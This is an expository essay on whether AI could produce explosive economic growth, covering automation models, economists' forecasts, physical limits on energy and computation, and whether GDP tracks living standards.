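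AI might therefore keep finding new directions in fields with cheap tests, but rely in other fields on directions that people opened. To avoid this, AI researchers would need to make new observations as well as analyse old ones. Hao and colleagues argue that major discoveries have been most consistently linked to new ways of observing nature, and that AI should expand what scientists can sense and measure. An AI that could design and build a new kind of microscope would be less likely to run out of questions than one that had only the existing literature.

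## How far could the rest of the economy hold growth back?

Even if AI researchers never ran short of good ideas, people would still have to build factories, treat patients and grant permits. Technology could then advance quickly while total output grew slowly. The gap between the two growth rates depends partly on what people spend their money on once some goods become very cheap.

### Why slow sectors gain weight

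Real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. When a good gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it. But if the elasticity of substitution between goods is below 1, they don't buy enough extra to keep their spending on it constant, so its weight shrinks.

Suppose digital goods make up 20% of spending and productivity in making them grows by 30% a year, while productivity in everything else grows by 1%. With a fixed workforce, total output at first grows by 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8% a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, digital goods fall to 7% of spending after ten years and 2% after twenty. Growth falls to 2.9% and then 1.6%, even though digital productivity still grows by 30% a year. If the elasticity were 1, the share would stay at 20% and growth at 6.8%.

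Coey (2025) considers the extreme case where people want computer code and housing in fixed proportions. At the start, half of all workers write code and half build houses. As programmers become more productive, fewer are needed to write the code people want, and the rest move into building houses. In the end nearly everyone builds houses, output of both goods has doubled, and growth has stopped.

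A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American private business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that cheap computing never lifted long-run American growth above its usual 2% a year. The inventions of the past 150 years may all have been needed just to keep growth at that rate.

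### Infinite software

Charles Jones, who wrote this paper with Christopher Tonetti, likes to ask what would happen if software became infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula from the earlier example of writing and checking code becomes

total = 1 ÷ (0.02 ÷ software + 0.98 ÷ everything else).

Both inputs start at 1. If software becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero and GDP rises to 1 ÷ 0.98, a one-time gain of about 2%. At an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti think is more realistic, the gain is below 1%.

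They repeat the exercise for all work a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, by half at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75. They base their choice of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values should be too high for substitution between tasks, because they also reflect firms' ability to shift a task from workers to machines.

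The 2% figure covers only what the economy would gain from unlimited amounts of what software does now. Better software might also drive lorries or run warehouses, which would move work out of the slow 98%. Automated research could also improve that 98% directly. How much these effects matter depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks.

### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate this from American data. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and for each task

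output = machine productivity × machines + worker productivity × workers.

Machines can fully replace workers within a task, but the tasks are weak links that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. A firm automates a task once machines can do it as cheaply as workers, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

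TFP growth in the model is therefore

baseline + capital's share of income × gap.

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with any other source of productivity, and the gap is how much faster machines improve than people.

There are no official statistics on automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines performed at different dates. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers who concentrate on fewer tasks produce more, and this effect is large enough to explain all the growth in labour's productivity. The baseline is about −0.1% a year. The gap is at least 3 percentage points a year in every sector and 3.6 in private business as a whole. Capital earned 35% of income on average,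 so these figures imply TFP growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which is roughly the actual rate.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42% as it did. The gap would then have added almost nothing to growth, and 87% of private-sector TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. If AI only became better at work that machines already do, its contribution to growth would shrink in the same way.

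The 87% loss depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The loss also depends on the elasticity, rising from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved the old machines just as quickly with no new uses in prospect.

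The headline numbers have changed between drafts. An abstract of the February version, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more using a slightly different definition, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised automation's share of past growth as "around half". The general pattern is more certain than any of these figures, because it arises whenever tasks are weak links and machines improve much faster than people.

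### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, output growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

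The slow simulation has a surprising destination. Let Φ (phi) stand for the strength of the feedback from one round of automation to the next. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, and if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at

Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ),

where n is the growth rate of the population. Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95 on past patterns, so with n at 1% the economy is heading for growth of 19% a year. It approaches that rate so gradually that nobody alive today would see it. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%, and if it were 1.05, growth would explode. A small error in the historical estimates therefore changes the distant future completely.

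If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, output would grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that may resist automation for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building.

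Both simulations leave out the case where research has passed the handoff but the rest of the economy has not. In the model, research uses the same mix of machines and people as all other production, so it becomes fully automated only when everything else does.

### Objections to the calibration

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related complaint about an earlier version of the paper. The model in that version has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI faster than it improves tractors or hospitals. Coey also doubts that the parameters will stay the same. AI might help scientists recombine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would lower β and raise λ. If so, forecasts based on data from before AI had these abilities would understate future growth.

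Coey also objects that new ideas in the model help all automated tasks equally, whereas firms have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. An airline that is short of mechanics gains more from a repair robot than from a better booking system. The objection is fair when applied to AI researchers, who could switch fields overnight. But firms had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical pace of automation already reflects much effort aimed at bottlenecks.

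Coey also suggests treating AI as a digital workforce that grows with investment instead of as ordinary machinery. In the task equation, a digital worker that can do a task unaided has the same effect as a machine that can do it. The change would matter if companies could add digital workers much faster than they have added other machines, which seems likely for office work but much less likely for plumbing.

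The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the pace Jones and Tonetti project is too slow. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of work. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general physical labour around 2030 and output to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. In the version of the paper the blogger discusses, growth reached 13% in the fastest scenario. If no essential task needed a person, the extent to which slow human tasks hold up the rest would matter much less.

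However, the case for that date is weak. It relies on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and on a claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Robots also need hands, batteries and factories, and Bayesian Investor agrees that hardware is now the main constraint. The computer-industry simulation already allows for a sharp break with the past, so the dispute is mostly about whether the break could be even sharper.

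In Jones and Tonetti's own equations, growth depends heavily on how fast machines take over human tasks. As long as capital's share of income holds steady, each 1% of the remaining human tasks automated in a year adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth in output per worker. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, automation adds 2.4 points, and the human share of tasks halves about every 40 years. At 10% a year, it would add 14 points, and the human share would halve every seven years. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that fast enough automation overcomes weak links. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks makes growth slow when automation is slow, but it doesn't cap the growth rate while machines keep taking over the remaining tasks.

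### Forecasts for the next decade

Estimates for the next few years differ almost as widely as the simulations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 without assigning probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI performs or assists with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
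| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than double |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in 2030 (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth in 2030 (1.0% without AI) | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

For comparison, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026).

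In the substantial scenario, labour earns 60% of income, AI takes part in 12% of human tasks, and it cuts their cost by 0.45 in logarithmic terms. Multiplying these (0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45) gives a TFP gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more because companies also buy more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. If investors supplied capital more slowly, GDP would be only about 21% higher instead of 32%, so growth depends heavily on the speed of construction and financing even when AI is very capable.

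In the model, faster research contributes almost nothing to these numbers. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because physical tasks hold research back and a bigger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues also leave out advances in robotics and some of the feedback from research to automation, so they regard the effect on innovation as probably a lower bound. Anthropic acknowledges in *What will our economic future look like?* that more than one economist who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress. The model also takes AI's abilities as given, and Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Faster AI research could therefore be essential to reaching 15% growth, even though the gain in the model comes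 from AI taking over existing office work.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding. They also show that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace labour. Their doubts concern five assumptions, all of which they think must hold:

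- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, personal services or scarce physical goods.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

The spending assumption is the most important for the long run because it is where weak links enter. If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time. But they are connected, since an AI that could automate research would probably also automate much other work, and some may not be strictly necessary. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% for a year with AI involved in less than a third of human tasks and only slightly faster progress in other technology.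 To keep growing at that rate for decades, an economy would need much more of what the assumptions describe.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how large the economy would become before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Thinking about size first is a good check on careless forecasts, but it is weaker as an argument against fast growth, because people judge which sizes are believable from their experience of an economy that grows by about 2% a year.

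Moll has also bet against explosive growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so someone could take that side while thinking the growth will probably not happen.

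Several of these economists work for AI companies. The scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic hired Korinek on leave from his university, and Charles Jones is on leave from Stanford to work there, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force*. Imas is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Moll is a professor at the London School of Economics, according to the British Academy's *Professor Benjamin Moll FBA*, and commented on a draft of the Anthropic scenarios. An employer's interests could affect which questions its economists ask, but the optimists and sceptics here don't split neatly by employer, since Jones co-wrote both the simulation that reaches 2.5% in 2075 and the scenario that reaches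 15% in 2030.

### What current productivity figures can show

American data show no clear acceleration so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. That effect comes from spending on AI and would appear even if the finished data centres were useless.

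These figures fit all three Anthropic scenarios. Korinek and colleagues start each one from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14% of human tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work within them. Their multiplication gives a total gain in TFP of 0.3% or 0.4% since 2024. Over two years, that is too small to stand out from the normal ups and downs of productivity. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

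The figures are even less informative about growth after a handoff. As in Benjamin Jones's estimates for research, most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making tasks that account for 90% of spending infinitely productive raises output tenfold, and 99% raises it a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation compares an economy that eventually automates every task, causing growth to explode, with one that never automates the last 3% and slows to 0.5% growth a year. Productivity statistics could not distinguish the two for about 75 years.

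Past data are a better guide to the parts of the economy that would still depend on people after research no longer did. For example, they show how long firms take to adopt new methods. But slow adoption by itself only postpones growth. If hospitals always used equipment designed ten years earlier, a doubling in the pace of medical research would reach patients ten years late, after which hospital equipment would improve as fast as the newest designs. Growth would stay low for much longer if people came to spend most of their income on things that no new equipment improves, such as an hour of a particular nurse's company.

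## Where are the physical limits, and how soon could they be reached?

Scarce nurses and slow permits can hold output back for a long time, but only physical limits make it certain that growth will end. Energy, matter and heat limit output, and technology is limited because physics allows only a finite number of useful improvements. How soon an economy reaches these limits depends much more on how fast it grows than on exactly how high they are.

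### Why growth has to level off

At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that 8,200 years of such growth would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20.

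In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky considers the objection that the value of output might keep rising after its physical quantity stops growing, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. The atom count therefore doesn't strictly prove that growth must stop, but continued growth would require enormous improvements in quality. If population and materials stayed fixed, 2% annual growth would make the average person's consumption worth 400 million times today's after 1,000 years.

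The upper limit for technology is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity. Growth that ends there has reached a plateau, while growth that ends earlier for lack of research has stagnated.

Growth that starts out explosive also has to slow in a finite system, usually along an S-shaped curve, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*. A simple version of such a curve is

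growth rate = r × (1 − A ÷ M),

where M is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of r, so growth figures give almost no warning. At 2% a year, technology would take more than 230 years to go from 1% of the ceiling to half of it. If it doubled every year at first, it would take less than seven.

### Energy and heat

People use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times as much as we use now. That estimate counts all the energy in the sunlight, whereas Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* assumes solar panels that convert about a quarter of it. Covering all of Earth's land with such panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times the 18 terawatts we use today,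 so a hundredfold increase would need nearly a third of the land.

Nuclear fusion could supply more, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, whereas fusion, fission and power beamed from space add extra heat. Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Without climate feedbacks, using fusion to increase total energy use a hundredfold would warm the planet by about 1°C, and a thousandfold increase would warm it by about 9°C.

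The physicist Tom Murphy calculates in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that if energy use on Earth kept growing at slightly more than 2% a year, water would boil at the surface in a little over 400 years. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also puts the thermodynamic limit less than 400 years away. These dates assume growth near past rates. Energy use would take about 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, but only ten years if it doubled every year, so waste heat could become a serious problem within about a decade of such growth.

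Output can grow faster than energy use if production becomes more efficient, but this delays the heat limit only briefly when growth is fast. Cutting the energy needed per unit of output to a tenth would postpone it by 116 years at 2% growth, but by just over three years if output doubled every year.

Moving industry into space would avoid the heat limit on Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, or roughly 2 × 10^13 times what people now use. Energy use growing at 2% a year would take about 1,500 years to reach that level.

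### Computation

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and cites estimates by Bostrom that it could eventually reach 10^54. Growing by those 33 orders of magnitude would take about 800 years at 10% a year, or about 110 years if capacity doubled every year. Both capacity estimates are uncertain, but with yearly doubling, an error of a factor of 1,000 in either would move the date by only ten years.

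Energy limits computation too. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-18 joules per operation. Current AI chips use roughly 10^-12, so chips could become some 350,000 times as efficient. At that minimum, the Sun's whole output would power about 10^44 operations a second. Colder computers, or designs that erase fewer bits, would raise this limit.

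On the same assumptions, 10^54 operations a second would need the energy of billions of stars. After 110 years, machines moving at the speed of light would have travelled only 110 light-years in a galaxy more than 100,000 light-years across. Yearly doubling would therefore have to stop after about 76 years, near the limit set by the Sun's energy. The number of stars within reach could then grow no faster than the cube of time, so the growth rate t years after expansion began would be at most 3 ÷ t, or 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

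The table shows how long energy use, compute or output would take to reach each limit at three growth rates. The last two rows do not account for the speed of light.

| Ceiling | Multiple of today's level | At 2% a year | At 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power from all of Earth's land | 330 | 290 years | 61 years | 8 years |
| Energy equal to all sunlight reaching Earth | 10,000 | 470 years | 97 years | 13 years |
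| Energy equal to the Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,500 years | 320 years | 44 years |
| Compute powered by the whole Sun | 10^23 | 2,700 years | 560 years | 76 years |
| Compute of 10^54 operations a second | 10^33 | 3,800 years | 800 years | 110 years |
| One present world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 8,100 years | 1,700 years | 230 years |

### How fast machines can copy themselves

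Whether output could double every year depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained rise in the rate of industrial growth, once robots can do nearly all skilled work. It argues that energy and minerals are so plentiful that the explosion could continue up to "a very high plateau".

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly physical output could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumes robots and computer chips replace the workers, then calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in less than two years with construction delays, even without new inventions. If half of output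 were consumed instead, it would double every 20 months.

This speed assumes an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and a switch to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Minerals matter less, since mining is only about 1% of output and even much costlier ores would barely slow growth. Automation itself is the least certain step, because nobody has yet built robots that can do all the work in those 402 industries.

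Better technology could make copying even faster. Binder's energy study describes a solar panel as thin as the plastic sheets farmers lay over soil, built to last one year instead of 25. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. With factories and likely delays included, the energy supply could at best double every ten days to a month. Chips and robots have longer supply chains and might take longer. The solar design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, and most copper reserves at 1,000, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

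Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, uses biology to estimate how many robots one robot could build in a year. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell treats this as a lower bound for machines, which could probably multiply much faster. Evolution had no particular reason to maximise this speed, and an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself, whereas robots could divide the work along a specialised supply chain.

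The analogy has serious gaps. Most young octopuses die in the wild, so the species could reach 250,000 only with unlimited food and no losses. Octopuses also eat food in which other organisms have already gathered the energy and nutrients, whereas a robot economy would have to mine, smelt and generate power for itself. Binder's energy study makes a similar point about algae, which can double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

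Trammell accepts that this speed requires enough natural resources, but cites Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who argue that superintelligent robots told to copy themselves ever faster would probably reach a similar speed before resources ran short. Multiplying 250,000-fold in a year means doubling about every 20 days, which is within the range that Binder's energy study reaches by a very different method. By that study's estimates, however, the octopus's rate is close to the maximum for machines that depend on a power grid. Doubling times of several days remain possible only for nanotechnology that does all its work on site.

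Such speeds could not last long on Earth. If the energy supply doubled every 20 days, it would go from today's level to the limit of solar power on land in under six months. Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or cleared flight paths for private jets, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

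### Limits on output and limits on knowledge

Technology and output need not level off together. In Binder's calculation with the 2017 tables, output explodes while technology stands still. A technologically mature economy could keep growing for centuries by building known machines around new stars. Conversely, an economy at Earth's heat limit could keep discovering better medicines.

A ceiling on compute would affect both, since research progress fades once compute stops growing, but technology could advance a great deal first. In the ideas production function, when growth is steady, A rises in proportion to R^(λ ÷ β). With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, increasing compute 10^23-fold, to the level the Sun's entire output could power, would eventually support a 26-million-fold rise in TFP, equal to 1,300 years of growth at 1.3% a year. If compute doubled every year, most of that rise could come within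 76 years. No one has tested the equation anywhere near that range, and if physics allows less improvement, technology would mature before compute reached its ceiling.

For the nearer future, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That would be enough for more than 300 years of progress, not accounting for delays from slow experiments.

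In March 2025 they also expected the largest AI training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other practical limits stop the growth, probably within a decade. The limit on software is more distant. By one rough measure, language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and the brain is unlikely to be the best possible design. A software feedback loop could therefore run for a long time before it plateaus, unless software research becomes too difficult first.

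### Is little left to invent?

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding thinks the ceiling may be much closer. Drawing on the economist Robert Gordon, he argues that people have already made many of the easiest and most valuable inventions. He points to electric motors and to the best solar panels, which are already more than 40% efficient and so cannot become many times more efficient.

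According to Binder's energy study, the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. Titanium producers still rely on an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. If all production were as close to its limit as iron and aluminium, perfect technology would only double the output from each unit of energy. Growth of 2% a year would use up that gain in 35 years.

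A machine can be close to one physical limit and far from another. Most of the gain in Binder's solar design, for example, comes from using less material rather than converting more sunlight. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, while Binder's thinner panels would take days. Brains learn with much less computation than language models need, and algae can copy themselves in hours, so technologies with these abilities are physically possible. There is no such proof for other hoped-for technologies, and Genewein and colleagues caution that even superintelligent AI might not be able to cure ageing or build solar collectors around the whole Sun.

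Falling research productivity doesn't show how close technologies are to their physical limits. New drugs would become more expensive to find if few good ones remained, but also if thousands remained and were hard to identify. A survey of how far existing technologies are from their physical limits, weighted by what people spend on them, would be more informative. It would give little weight to motors and smelters and a lot to health care and housing, whose physical limits on cost and quality are unknown.

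Automated research would provide a more direct test. Suppose AI raised research effort a hundredfold in a field with cheap experiments and a large known gap between current technology and the physical limit. If several years of work produced almost nothing new, Vinding's view would become much more plausible. A similar failure in medicine would be weaker evidence, because clinical trials might not have finished.

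## Would faster technology show up as higher measured living standards?

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth predict measured output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output, as statistical agencies measure it, exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. MacAskill's bet with Moll likewise depends on American real GDP per person. People often use such figures to measure living standards too. This works for most past comparisons but could fail badly once AI research no longer needs humans, because measured growth depends on what people spend their money on as well as on how much technology improves.

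### How statisticians add apples to oranges

BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, illustrates the calculation with two kinds of fruit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |
| Total spending | $5 | $9 |

Spending rises by 80%, but much of the increase comes from higher prices. At year 1 prices, the value of the fruit rises from $5 to $6, or 20%. At year 2 prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9, or about 6%. BEA multiplies the two ratios, 6/5 and 9/8.5, and takes the square root, which gives growth of 12.7%. It repeats the calculation for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, a procedure called chaining. The answer is very close to the average growth of the quantities weighted by shares of spending, the definition of real GDP growth used so far.

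Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows why it stopped. The old method put American growth in 1998 at 4.5% using 1995 prices and 37.4% using 1970 prices, mainly because computing power was so expensive in 1970 that any increase in it looked enormous. Chaining removes the arbitrary base year, but it makes total growth over a long period depend on how people divided their spending in every year of that period.

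### When the sum measures welfare

According to Trammell, for this total to track how well off people are, everyone must have the same unchanging preferences. Those preferences must also be homothetic, meaning that a person whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything.

This is because one can then score any collection of goods with a single number, U, which doubles when every quantity doubles. Market prices reflect how much each good adds to U. If food takes 20% of spending, 1% more food raises both U and real GDP by 0.2%. Real GDP therefore grows exactly as fast as U. Since U depends only on what people have now, the order in which goods improved makes no difference.

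Coey's example of code and housing satisfies this condition, because rich and poor people want the two in the same proportions. So when measured growth stops in the example, living standards have stopped rising too. Slow growth caused by weak links is not in itself a measurement error.

But real preferences are not homothetic. A starving person spends a far larger share of income on food than Elon Musk does. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the microwave oven arrives in 2006 and the iPhone in 1971. Even with perfect data, the two countries could report very different growth over the 75 years, because a good adds more to GDP if it improves while people are spending a lot on it. Trammell concludes that real GDP is not really a quantity. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replies that physicists call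 the work done on an object a quantity even though it also depends on the path the object takes. In either case, GDP growth up to some date does not measure how well off people are at that date.

### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows by 1% a year. There is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from either good, since nobody gains much from a thousandth apple or from hearing the same piece all day.

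The invention makes people better off because they have as much food as before and music too. But real GDP growth falls from 5% to an average of food's 5% and music's 1%. Food's share of spending shrinks towards zero, like that of cheap digital goods, so growth approaches 1%.

In Trammell's formula, a number θ (theta) above 1 sets how quickly people tire of a good. Suppose θ is 2 and people spend equal amounts on food and quartets when both are already plentiful. Growth starts at 3%. Food's share of spending falls to an eighth after 50 years and 2% after a century, while growth slows to 1.5% and then 1.1%. Real GDP rises about fivefold over that century. If nobody had invented quartets, it would have risen about 131-fold, even though people would have had the same amount of food and no music.

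If the musicians then stopped playing, real GDP would fall further. People would have exactly what they would have had if quartets had never existed, but their measured GDP would be much lower.

The conflict is starker with a longer list of goods. Suppose the first good grows by 5% a year, the second by 5% ÷ 2, the third by 5% ÷ 3 and so on. Each good that people invent improves life but lowers long-run growth, which is 5% ÷ n when there are n goods. An economy with ten goods therefore grows by only 0.5% a year in the long run.

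Trammell gives two reasons why more variety might slow growth in practice. A fixed number of researchers must divide their time among more goods, and producers have less practice making new goods than old ones. The first reason would be weaker after the handoff, when the number of researchers could grow along with the number of goods.

### When every good becomes free

In another of Trammell's models, the production of every good eventually explodes, yet GDP growth never changes. Each good becomes cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free and people can have as much as they want, and this happens at a different time for each good. Something like this has happened to Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone can now read online for free. Readers spent their money on newer books instead, which were still scarce.

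Let i be the time left until a good becomes free. With the preferences Trammell assumes, each person buys −log(i) units of it. Its weight in spending is −4 × i × log(i), and its quantity grows at the rate −1 ÷ (i × log(i)). The weight times the growth rate is 4 for every i, so GDP grows at a rate of 4 per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary. If it is 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year forever.

| Years until the good is free | Units each person buys | Spending on it, relative to the average good | Growth in its quantity per year |
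|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 10.9% |

In each row, the third column times the fourth is about 2%. New goods grow quickly, but few people can afford much of them. Old goods grow even faster just before they become free, but by then people spend very little on them. Most spending goes on goods in between, which grow slowly.

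*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. If a constant number of new goods appears each year and each follows a typical product life cycle, measured GDP can keep growing at a positive rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. Trammell tentatively suggests that this kind of process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since families became smaller.

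In the model, faster progress can still raise measured growth. If AI doubled the speed of the whole sequence, so that every good became free in half the time, growth would double to 4%. Trammell accepts that machines doing everything 100 times as fast would be a strong reason to expect much faster measured growth. Growth would stay low only if AI also changed which goods appear and how quickly each one improves.

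### Why GDP usually works

GDP per person is still a good guide to where and when people live well. In any year, people in richer countries can buy more of the goods that exist. In a recession, output of most goods falls at the same time. Over the past century, both GDP and the range of available goods have grown. All three patterns would hold even in the economy where every invention lowers growth.

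None of them compares two possible futures in which people invent different goods. Trammell imagines a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two futures has happened, and argues that we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. His examples prove that the future with slower growth can be the better one. How often it would be better depends on which technologies are likely, and he does not try to estimate that.

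### Ordinary measurement problems

Critics of GDP usually point to other faults. A meal counts if a restaurant cooks it but not if a family does, and a free app adds little to GDP however much people like it. Better data could in principle fix these problems. One project, GDP-B, surveys people about how much money they would accept to give up a free product.

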